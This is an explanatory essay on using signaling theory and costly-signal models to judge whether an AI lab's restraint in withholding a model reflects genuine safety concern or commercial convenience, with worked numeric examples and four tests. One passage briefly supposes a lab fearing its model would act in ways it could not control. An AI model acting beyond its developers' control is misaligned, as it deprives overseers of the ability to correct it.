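# Costly signaling tests for whether an AI lab's restraint reflects safety concern

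## How a costly act can reveal a motive

Signaling theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how one party can convince another of something only the first party knows. Economists developed it for job applicants facing employers, biologists have a version for animals choosing mates, and political scientists have one for governments that threaten each other in a crisis. It also bears on labs, the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A lab sometimes holds back a model it could have released and says the model is dangerous, and outsiders then have to decide what that shows.

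CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that in April 2026 the AI lab Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plan to release to the public. After such an announcement, a rival has to decide whether to hurry its own release, a regulator has to decide how far to trust the lab next time, and an investor may wonder whether the product works.

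Restraint here means a lab's choice to delay, limit, cancel or refuse something it could have built, released or sold. Restraint is safety-motivated if the lab would not have chosen it without concern about harm to others. It is convenient if the lab would have chosen it for commercial, legal or technical reasons alone. For example, the model may cost too much to run, the lab's lawyers may be worried, or a few large customers may pay more for something the public cannot have.

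A lab's managers know how much they worry about harm and outsiders do not, which makes the worry private information. Outsiders learn little by asking, because the statement "we held this back for safety" is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that it costs the same to publish whether or not it is true. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) cites Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic result that cheap talk can still inform when sender and receiver want similar things. But lab and outsider want different things when the question is whether the lab deserves trust, since any lab would like to look careful, so the outsider has to look at the lab's acts.

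### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an act can carry information that a statement cannot. In his example, an employer cannot see how productive each applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Both kinds can get education, which does not make them more productive. An amount of education y costs a less productive applicant y in money, time and effort, and costs a more productive applicant half as much.

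Now suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least k units of education are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pays wages to match. Applicants then have no reason to get any amount of education other than zero or k. The less productive applicant nets 1 without schooling and 2 − k with it, and so skips school if k is above 1. The more productive applicant nets 1 without schooling and 2 − k/2 with it, and so goes to school if k is below 2. For any k between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicant goes to school. At k = 1.5, for example, schooling would leave the less productive applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, but it leaves the more productive one with 1.25 instead of 1. The employer's experience then confirms the belief, so the employer keeps paying the same wages.

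The sender's type is the hidden trait that observers are trying to infer. An outcome is separating if different types act differently, so that the act reveals the type. It is pooling if they act alike, so that the act reveals nothing. Spence's market can pool in two ways. Suppose the two groups are equal in size. If the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to people without schooling, and k is above 1, nobody goes to school. If instead the employer assumes that anyone without schooling is worth only 1, and k is as low as 0.4, everybody goes to school and earns 1.5. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist and burden everyone who meets it, yet convey no information. Similarly, if AI labs customarily held back each new model for some months, the practice might prevent harm, but it would not help anyone tell the labs apart.

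Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for those who have the hidden trait, but he also showed that this is not enough for signaling to work. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not deter less productive applicants and three would not be worthwhile for more productive ones, so education could not signal productivity.

Spence's set-up fits AI labs poorly in one respect, because he wrote about people who enter the market so seldom that they have no reputation for honest signaling to protect. The few leading AI labs face the same audiences repeatedly, so a lab may keep its word today because it wants people to believe it next year. This is a reason to include reputation explicitly in the model.

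### A model of a lab's choice

Suppose a lab has a finished model it could release. Restraint would lose it revenue R but earn it a reputational reward B, in goodwill from customers, regulators, recruits and the press. Restraint would also avoid a harm to others. Let H be the amount the lab would give up to prevent that harm, regardless of the harm's actual size. The lab holds the model back if B + H is greater than R.

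A lab's type is its value of H. Suppose H is 300 for a concerned lab and 20 for an indifferent one, which can be read as millions of dollars. The table shows each lab's net gain from restraint, B + H − R, for three settings of R and B.

| R | B | Concerned lab (H = 300) | Indifferent lab (H = 20) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 150 | +50, restrains | −230, releases | Separating |
| 400 | 450 | +350, restrains | +70, restrains | Pooling on restraint |
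| 800 | 150 | −350, releases | −630, releases | Pooling on release |

With R = 400 and B = 150, only the concerned lab restrains, so restraint identifies it. If the reward B rises to 450, the indifferent lab restrains too. Restraint still means forgoing 400, so an outsider who looked only at the lost revenue could not tell the two situations apart. With R = 800 and B = 150, even the concerned lab releases, because restraint would cost more than its concern is worth to it. A release therefore does not prove indifference either.

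The gap between the two labs is 280 in every row (300 minus 20), but restraint separates them only when one lab's figure is positive and the other's is negative. This happens when the revenue forgone, less the reputational reward, lies between 20 and 300. That range corresponds to Spence's k between 1 and 2. In both cases, the act must cost the two types different amounts, and the cost must be high enough to deter one type but not the other.

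In the row with B = 450, the concerned lab's restraint is convenient even though its concern is real. B exceeds R, so the lab would have held the model back even with H at zero. Whether a lab cares is a separate question from whether its concern led to a particular decision, and outsiders usually have to rely on evidence about the second.

So far both labs forgo the same R, which makes the outsider's task easier. Suppose the indifferent lab has a buggy product or too few chips to serve it, so that release would bring in only 160. With B = 150 it now restrains, because restraint yields 170, but its reasons have nothing to do with harm. Spence noted in a footnote that the cost of a signal can track one hidden trait and not another. Here, labs that care about harm give up little by restraining, but so do labs with little to sell. An outsider who has no independent estimate of R may therefore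 mistake a weak product or a chip shortage for concern about harm.

### Why waste is not the point

An act that hurts the actor more does not necessarily prove more, though biologists spent decades on the idea that it does. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail convinces peahens because it is a handicap that only a fit male can survive. He later extended this to all signals, arguing that they had to be costly to be reliable. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a mathematical model of the handicap principle and presented it as support for Zahavi's main claims, and the principle became the standard explanation of honest signals.

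*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) states that Grafen's model requires the marginal cost of advertising, the cost of displaying a little more, to be greater for worse males. Grafen nonetheless wrote that honesty "necessitates waste". *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that these are two different ideas and that the model supports only the condition on marginal costs. On this account, a healthy male with a long tail wastes nothing, because he invests as much as his condition makes worthwhile. A sickly male who tried to match him would lose more than he gained. The cost a cheat would face keeps the signal honest. A cost to the honest sender is neither necessary nor sufficient, and types of sender can differ in the benefits they expect as well as in their costs.

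*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general proof of the claim in its title. In its models, an honest signal can have any cost in equilibrium, including a negative one, where the sender profits from the signal whatever the receiver does. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) restates the position, and its subtitle credits trade-offs "rather than costs or handicaps".

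The same is true in the lab model. Suppose restraint means forgoing 30 and brings no reputational reward. The concerned lab would end up 270 ahead by its own values and the indifferent lab 10 behind, so only the concerned lab shows restraint. If restraint instead means forgoing 800 but earns 800 in reputation, both labs choose it, and outsiders learn nothing about their motives even though the sacrifice looks much larger.

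Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to this structure. Számadó and colleagues had 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest play a game in which a signaller of high or low quality chose a weak or a strong signal, and a receiver then decided whether to give the signaller a prize worth 1,200 forints. Nine versions of the game varied the price of the strong signal for high-quality signallers, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received 100. The versions also varied how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one: nothing for either type, 1,500 forints for both, or 1,500 for low-quality signallers and 200 for high-quality ones. With a prize of 1,200, the last arrangement makes the strong signal worth sending only for high-quality signallers. That arrangement influenced honesty much more than the price of the strong signal did, and honesty stayed very high even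 when high-quality signallers were paid to send it. However, the students could read the payoffs in their instructions.

### Signals and indices

Spence took a further distinction, between signals and indices, from the political scientist Robert Jervis (*The Logic of Images in International Relations*, 1970). In Spence's usage, a signal is an observable feature that the sender can alter, such as education, and an index is one that the sender cannot alter, such as age. A person's past record is also an index, since nobody can change it now. The biologist John Maynard Smith used the related term "index signals" for displays that physical constraints make impossible to fake.

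A lab's blog post about a delay is a signal. What the lab did with its previous models is an index, and so, over a few months, is the number of chips it has to run models on. Outsiders learn mostly about R from indices like the chip count. If a lab visibly lacks the computing capacity to serve a large model to the public, it would have limited the release regardless of any concern about harm, so its announcement should count for less.

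Spence noted that some alterable features can be treated as fixed, because altering them costs so much compared with what the sender could gain that nobody does it for show. His example was owning a house when applying for a loan. Some acts of restraint may be similar. If R is far larger than any reward the lab could hope for, outsiders can rule out display as the motive. They still have to rule out the other convenient motives, such as withholding a product because it does not work.

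### How far one act should move a belief

Outsiders can only guess at a real lab's R, B and H, so clean separation is rare. Under uncertainty the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how probable the restraint is if the lab is safety-motivated, divided by how probable it is if the lab is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, has a simple form in terms of odds:

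posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investor starts with odds of 1:2 that a lab is safety-motivated, a probability of about 33%. The investor thinks a safety-motivated lab would hold back a model like this one with probability 0.6, and any other lab with probability 0.2. If the lab holds the model back, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the odds to 3:2 and the probability to 60%.

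If the lab had released the model instead, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.8, or one half. The odds would have fallen to 1:4 and the probability to 20%, which is still well above zero. A sceptic who started at odds of 1:9 and accepted the same ratio of 3 for restraint would end at 3:9, or 25%, so two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the lab. Because only the ratio matters, restraint that a caring lab would show nine times in ten is no evidence of concern if an uncaring lab would show it just as often.

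In a perfectly separating outcome the ratio is infinite, and under pooling it is 1. Ratios in between often arise because B depends on what outsiders believe. Suppose R = 400 and B = 450 again, but the whole 450 is a reward for being thought concerned, which shrinks in proportion as outsiders grow less sure. Outsiders initially put the probability that the lab is concerned at one third. If both types always restrained, that probability would stay at one third, the reward would drop to 150, and the indifferent lab (150 + 20 against 400) would stop copying. If it never copied, restraint would prove concern, the reward would return to 450, and the indifferent lab would gain by copying again. The result is what game theorists call a hybrid outcome, in which the indifferent lab copies about 9% of the time and restraint leaves outsiders about 84% sure that the lab is concerned.

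Copying therefore undermines its own reward if that reward depends on people believing the lab is sincere. Free publicity and the appeal of a product that few can buy depend little or not at all on that belief. When these benefits make up most of B, the pooling is stable.

### Four ways for a signal to cost something

Political scientists classify costly signals by when and under what conditions the sender bears the cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) begins with two kinds that James Fearon defined in 1997 for states in a crisis. A sunk-cost signal costs the state something at the outset but does not change the relative value of fighting and giving way. Tying hands raises the cost of backing down later if a challenger appears, and otherwise costs nothing. For a lab, tying hands means making a public commitment that will be costly to break.

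Quek noticed that these definitions differ in both when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Sunk costs fall at the start and can't be recovered whatever the sender does next, while tied-hands costs fall later and only on a sender who breaks its word. Quek named the other two combinations. Installment costs fall in the future regardless of what the sender does, like the upkeep of an overseas military base. Reducible costs fall at the start, but a sender who follows through recovers some of the value. Evacuating families from a border before a war is an example, since the effort makes fighting less costly but is largely wasted if no fighting comes.

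*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the scheme to AI. The examples below are CSET's.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does conduct afterwards change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Large investments in testbeds and other facilities for evaluating AI |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it falls only on a sender who reneges | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
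| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, a sender can offset it over time | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a sunk cost is lost whether or not the sender backs down. It also omits the comparison between labs that care about safety and labs that don't, which is needed to judge the examples. A testing facility may help a lab ship better products, and interpretability research may help engineers find bugs. If an indifferent lab would make the same investment for those reasons, the investment doesn't reveal a motive, however expensive it is. CSET does warn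 that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and in a case study on private companies and large language models, it interprets Anthropic's early delay of Claude as an installment cost.

One weakness of installment costs is that a sender who has promised to keep incurring them can stop. Quek proposes also tying the sender's hands, so that stopping carries a penalty.

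Tying hands can both reveal a lab's type when it makes the promise and change what the lab does later, and these effects are easy to confuse. Keeping the promise is evidence about motive only if release is worth more to the lab than the penalty for breaking it. Suppose a lab has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test, the penalty for breaking the promise is 450, and keeping it brings no other reward. If release is worth 400, both the concerned and the indifferent lab keep their word, so an outsider learns nothing about motive. If release is worth 600, the concerned lab still keeps the promise because it would lose 750 (450 + 300) by releasing, while the indifferent lab breaks it because it would lose only 470 (450 + 20). If release is worth 800, both labs break it.

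Patell and Guest (2026) address a more extreme form of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could assure other governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could feign restraint until the technology gave it overwhelming power and then renege, so a penalty has to exceed even that state's expected gain. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because the standard models hold the sender's type fixed, while real governments change their leaders and leaders change their minds. Their argument concerns states, but a lab's executives and owners change too, and its revenue from a given model can grow a great deal between the time it makes a promise and the time it has to keep it. An honest signal may therefore be a poor guide to how the same company will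 act three years later.

### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested whether audiences respond to these costs in an experiment with 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read that Country X and Country Z were disputing territory and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four mechanisms and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had already paid the cost and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

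| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Cost 10 against cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | p < 0.001 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | p = 0.035 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | p = 0.147 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | p < 0.001 |

For sunk costs, tying hands and installment costs, a small cost made a signal no more credible than no cost did. Average credibility was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though none of these drops was statistically significant. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may indicate a lack of resolve. With reducible costs, however, credibility rose with each increase in cost.

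Quek claims in the abstract that every mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high. The evidence for installment costs is thin, because a high cost improved credibility over a low one (p = 0.040) but not clearly over no cost. In the column for cost 0, all four groups read about a threat that cost X nothing, yet their averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread of 1.34 points is larger than the 0.85-point effect of a high sunk cost. Since Quek assigned people at random, the spread probably comes from the wording of the vignettes, which makes comparisons within a row much safer than comparisons between rows.

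In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read the costless threat found it credible, which is more than theory would suggest. In Quek's earlier signaling games, played for real incentives, senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the act did carry information. Yet receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had sunk costs.

The participants were individuals judging a stranger's threat to fight, and they had nothing at stake. Quek deliberately removed history, identity and reputation to isolate each mechanism. A rival lab or a regulator, by contrast, has staff, information about the sender and much to lose from a mistake. Quek cites a study in which an elite sample read costly signals much as the general public did, which is some reason to think expertise matters less than one might expect, but that study also concerned international relations. Because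 Quek's participants only received signals, their answers are evidence about how audiences interpret a cost, not about whether a lab that cares about harm is more likely to incur it. Quek also gave them the cost as a number from 0 to 10. Nobody outside a lab has that number, and the lab has reason to exaggerate it.

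## Four tests for an AI lab's restraint

When a lab holds back a model and gives safety as the reason, an outsider should first ask what else could explain the decision. Most of the alternatives fall under six headings:

- The product is not ready, and releasing it would disappoint customers.
- Computing capacity is short, so the lab could not serve everyone who wanted the model.
- Legal exposure is high, and the lab expects lawsuits or penalties to cost more than sales would bring in.
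- Scarcity raises the price, because some customers pay more for what few others can have.
- Secrecy protects a lead, since rivals can't study or copy a model they have never used.
- Waiting lets a rival bear the first costs, such as finding out how regulators and the public will react.

Any of these can be true of a lab that is also worried about harm, but finding one makes the lab's restraint weaker evidence of that worry.

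Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signaling theory to how developers convey that their technology will benefit society. Rosenstock asks how hard a signal is to fake, and notes that a costly signal may be incompatible with staying competitive.

Each of the four tests below checks for restraint that a lab unconcerned about safety would have been unlikely to show. A test gives a false positive if it credits safety concern to a lab whose restraint was merely convenient, and a false negative if it misses restraint that was motivated by safety.

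### Revenue forgone

The quantity to estimate is how much more the lab would have earned by releasing the model than it earned by holding it back. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it can be much smaller than it looks if the lab is short of computing capacity.

Suppose a lab has only enough chips to run one large model for the public. A new model would bring in $900 million a quarter, and the lab's older model brings in $700 million on the same chips. If both cost the same to run, withholding the new model costs the lab $200 million a quarter, although a headline might put the sacrifice at $900 million. A lab with enough chips to run both could earn, say, $1.5 billion a quarter from them, so withholding the new one would cost it $800 million.

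A restricted release shrinks the loss further. Suppose the lab with too few chips devotes a tenth of them to a few companies that want the new model, and the older model earns $630 million on the rest. If those companies pay $150 million, the lab takes in $780 million, which is $120 million less than a general release would have earned. If they pay $300 million, it takes in $930 million, or $30 million more than a general release.

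A large estimated revenue loss is strong evidence against three of the commercial explanations. An unfinished product would have earned little, a lab short of chips loses only the difference between what two models would earn, and a lab profiting from scarcity may lose nothing. The estimate is less useful against the explanations of legal exposure and secrecy, because outsiders can roughly estimate sales from prices and usage but have little idea what a lab expects to pay in lawsuits or what a few months' lead is worth to it. The lab may also be using the withheld model itself, for example to write code, and revenue does not include that benefit.

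Delays need separate treatment from cancellations, because a lab that releases three months late still collects most of its sales. Qi's preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models competing firms that can improve their products by taking more time or gain a first-mover advantage by releasing early. In such a market, some waiting is profitable even for a firm with no interest in preventing harm. Only sales that a delay permanently loses should count as forgone, minus the value that the extra time adds to the product.

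False positives come mainly from bad estimates of lost revenue. The test depends on the revenue the lab's managers expected when they made the decision, but outsiders usually have only the lab's own forecasts or the guesses of enthusiastic investors. If the managers privately thought the model would sell poorly, a large published figure overstates what the lab gave up. False negatives arise because a worried lab may have little to give up. The lab that lost $200 million might have been willing to lose $800 million, but nobody can tell. A small loss should therefore barely change an observer's opinion.

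### Persistence after rivals release

A lab with the best model on the market can often delay a release without losing much business, since its customers have no better alternative. Once a rival offers something comparable, customers can switch, and each further month of restraint costs the lab more. One useful test is therefore how long a lab keeps withholding a model after a rival has released one with the same worrying capability, and how much business it loses meanwhile. The comparison has to include safeguards, because a rival's model that refuses dangerous requests doesn't really give customers that capability.

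Persistence is good evidence that the lab was not waiting for a rival to test the public's reaction, since a lab with that plan would release soon afterward. It also counts against secrecy as the motive, because secrecy is worth much less once a rival can do the same thing. It does not rule out a faulty product or a shortage of chips. A lab whose model does not work will hold out as long as the most conscientious lab, so persistence alone is not enough to tell them apart.

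The false negatives are harder to deal with, because a sincere lab may also release its model once a rival has. Suppose a lab fears that criminals would use its model to break into computers. While nobody else offers such a model, the lab would give up $300 million to avoid the harm from releasing its own. After a rival's release, criminals already have a tool, so a second one adds less harm, and the lab would give up only $40 million to avoid it. If withholding the model costs $200 million, the lab withholds it before the rival's release and sells it afterwards, even though it cares about crime as much as before. An indifferent lab that was waiting for the rival to go first would withhold and sell its model on the same dates.

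How well a rival's release excuses a lab's own depends on the harm the lab said it feared. If it feared criminal misuse, and criminals can already use the rival's model, a second release may add little risk. But if it feared that its model would act in ways it couldn't control, the rival's release doesn't make that model safer. A lab that cited loss of control and then released its model because a competitor had done so would need a further explanation.

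It also matters whether the rival has released or is only expected to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the objection that if an opponent is racing to build artificial general intelligence anyway, joining in adds only slightly to the risk. The paper replies that no actor is guaranteed to race, and that refraining makes opponents substantially less likely to do so. It takes no stand on what to do if the opponent is certain to race regardless. A lab whose rival has already released is close to that last case, but a lab that has only heard a rumor about a rival's plans is not, and releasing early may bring about the competition it says it is responding to.

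Labs themselves describe the pressure to compete as very strong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. That belief is convenient for people at labs that have not slowed down, but there is a theoretical case for it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that gain from arriving earlier and bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. Because the labs in this model race even though each stands to suffer from a catastrophe, giving in to competition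 is weak evidence of indifference. Resisting it at a real sacrifice is fairly strong evidence of concern.

### Publicity without marketing benefit

Outsiders learn nothing about a lab's motives when it holds back a model in secret. But announcing the decision may earn the lab praise, and saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Observers cannot fully resolve this problem, but they can ask how the publicity affected the lab's prices, funding and recruitment, and whether the announcement made the model look impressive. A lab benefits less commercially from explaining how its own controls failed, without offering a waiting list for the model, than from listing the model's impressive feats.

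This test mostly helps rule out scarcity as a sales tactic, because a lab that wants to charge more for exclusive access has to tell customers about it. It does little to rule out a shortage of chips or a fear of lawsuits, because a lab could present either as caution in a sober announcement.

Kelley's *The processes of causal attribution* (1973) summarizes his work on how people explain what others do. Under his discounting principle, people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when another plausible cause is present. If a lab's announcement doubles as an advertisement, they give less credit to its concern for safety. Under the augmenting principle, as Rosenfield and Stephan describe it, the stronger the influence that would have discouraged an act, the more an observer will emphasize its other causes. A lab that publishes an embarrassing failure just before a funding round has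 acted against an obvious interest, so its motive for publishing was presumably strong. Both principles describe how observers explain behavior, and those explanations can be wrong.

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, put discounting into an economic model. A person chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, and stops at the point where

marginal cost = v<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>y</sub>y + r

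Here v<sub>a</sub> is how much the person cares about contributing, y is the material reward per unit contributed, v<sub>y</sub> is how much the person values money, and r is the gain in reputation from contributing a little more. Observers can work out the sum of the three motives from the contribution, but not the size of each one.

Rewards therefore spoil the signal. In the simplest case, everyone cares equally about reputation, and concern for the cause is unrelated to love of money. The weight that observers should give a contribution when judging v<sub>a</sub> is then

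1 / (1 + y²σ<sub>y</sub>²/σ<sub>a</sub>²)

where σ<sub>y</sub>² and σ<sub>a</sub>² measure how much people vary in their love of money and in their concern. If the two vary equally, the weight is 1 with no reward, falls to one half at y = 1, and falls to one fifth at y = 2.

Publicity has a similar effect if people differ in how much they want to look good, because observers start to suspect that people contribute to improve their image. When visibility is already high, making contributions eight times as visible cuts the weight observers give them to about a quarter of what it was, so the average reputational incentive only doubles. For AI labs, this suggests that any one announcement of restraint should count for less when restraint attracts more attention.

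Bénabou and Tirole also find that an act's meaning can reverse once the reward covers the opportunity cost, because people then begin to read the act as a sign of greed. The lab in the earlier example passed that point when its restricted release earned $30 million more than a general release would have.

As evidence for their model, Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the money to a cancer charity. Men's answers changed much less (28%, 37% and 33%), which fits the model if women care more about seeming generous, as Bénabou and Tirole assume. A lab could try something similar by giving away the profit from a restricted release. But the participants were individuals with about $7 at stake, so the experiment is a poor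 guide to how far an investor or a regulator would discount a company's motives.

An embarrassing disclosure produces a false positive if the lab had no real choice, perhaps because a journalist already had the story or the law required a report. A lab can also disclose something embarrassing to gain a reputation for candor. False negatives are common because a sincere lab cannot stop the press from being impressed. It may even have a duty to seek attention, for instance if other companies need to be warned so they can repair their software.

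Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts, widely considered the most admirable, typically make up less than 1% of donations. For a lab, the nearest equivalent is restraint that it kept quiet about and someone else later revealed. A confidential report to a regulator comes fairly close, though the lab may still hope for the regulator's goodwill.

### Commitment in advance

A lab that discovers a fault in its model, or runs short of chips, can cite safety as the reason for the delay afterwards. This is harder if it said a year earlier which test result would make it stop. Evaluators should record when the lab made the promise, how precisely it defined the trigger, who decides whether the model has met it, and what the lab loses by breaking the promise. If the promise is precise and an outsider judges whether the model has met the trigger, it is good evidence against explanations the lab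 could not have foreseen, such as an unfinished product or a sudden shortage of capacity. It is weaker evidence against explanations such as legal exposure and secrecy, because a lab may know about those when it drafts the promise.

The chemical industry offers evidence on what happens when companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a program the US Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. Every CMA member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to work to reduce pollution but did not say by how much. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet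 glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the CMA did not require outside checks and had not expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned roughly a third of the facilities. The emissions figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of reports that US factories must file. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and measured its environmental performance as the difference between actual and predicted emissions.

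Larger firms, better-known firms, and firms that polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that version relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about the claim that the program made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member could cite real industry-wide progress without having improved any faster than non-members.

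They describe how a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without the standard, firms would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have told them apart by those differences. Once the worst polluters could sign the same standard as everyone else, membership revealed little about who was serious. In signaling terms, the program encouraged pooling. A single pledge signed by all AI labs could have the same effect, even if some of them mean it.

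For contrast, King and Lenox point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for US nuclear plants that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. It was backed by a federal regulator that could punish offenders. From this comparison they hypothesize that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". By 2002 the chemical industry was pointing to a new mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Chemical plants were easier to study than AI labs because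 the law made them report what they released, while no comparable requirement covers the models that labs decide not to sell.

The content of a promise matters as much as its enforcement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so a lab could comply fully without holding back. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

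False positives arise when a lab sets its threshold so high that it never expects to reach it, or at a point where stopping would suit the business anyway. A heavy penalty for breaking the promise also makes the test less informative, because even a lab indifferent to safety will keep its promise to avoid the penalty. False negatives are likely when a danger is new. A lab can't have promised in 2023 to stop over a problem that nobody had thought of until 2026, but its decision to stop may still be sincere. A lab that rewrites an old promise isn't necessarily acting in bad faith either, since the test in the original promise may have turned out to measure the wrong thing. In that case it helps to know whether the lab changed the rule before or after it knew the result.

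### When rivals suspect the warning

Competitors have a particular reason to be suspicious of a lab's restraint. Persuading rivals to slow down can help a lab get ahead of them, so it has a motive to exaggerate danger. None of the six commercial explanations covers this motive.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private early-warning system that may produce evidence of an approaching danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

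The model has two main results. The first is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its existing state after conditions have changed). Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high, and even a compelling warning fails to bring about joint action. The second is that a lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence, including accurate evidence. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

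This is theory, without data on how real labs respond to each other. It suggests that a lab that ignores a rival's warning may still take the danger seriously but distrust the rival. It also suggests that outsiders have less reason to believe a lab that publishes only its most alarming results than one that also publishes reassuring ones.

### Two checks for every case

All four tests assume that the restraint happened as the lab describes it, so one check is whether outsiders can verify that. Restraint is harder to observe than the threats that signaling theorists usually study. Patell and Guest describe their games as an inverted version of Fearon's, because the sender has to show that it will refrain from something rather than that it will fight. Outsiders can see an army march, but when a lab releases no product, they can't tell from that alone whether it is holding back or has no working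 model.

The gap between the capabilities labs have and those they show is wide enough that theorists include it in their models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competing AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag. To verify restraint, an outsider needs to know that a finished model existed, that the lab could have served it, and that the lab was not selling it privately. Press reports and leaked prices help a little. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the lab with access close to an employee's, could in principle confirm all three facts if the lab does not control what the evaluator publishes.

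However, better visibility does not always produce more restraint. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model of an AI race in which faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore keep both firms from stopping early, until detection is fast enough that they do so again. A lab that waits for its rival to stop first may still be worried about safety and acting carefully.

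The other check is whether several acts of restraint are independent evidence. An observer can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the acts are independent given the lab's motive. Suppose the observer starts at odds of 1:9 that a lab is safety-motivated and then sees it hold back three models, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the acts are independent, the combined ratio is 27, the odds rise to 27:9, and the probability is 75%. But if a single chip shortage could explain all three, a lab without any safety concern that held back the first model would almost certainly have held back the others. The second and third acts then add almost nothing, and the probability stays near the 25% it reached after the first.

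The same caution applies when all four tests concern one decision. If a product does not work but outsiders overvalue it, withholding it can look like a large sacrifice, and the lab will keep withholding it after rivals release theirs. The lab then appears to pass two tests because of one hidden fact. Several acts of restraint are stronger evidence together if their possible commercial explanations differ. If a lab delays a model when it has chips to spare, and in another year turns down a contract that needed hardly any chips, a chip shortage cannot explain both decisions. The count should also include models the lab released despite similar dangers. Labs announce restraint far more readily than its absence, so a list drawn from their own announcements will make almost any lab look careful.

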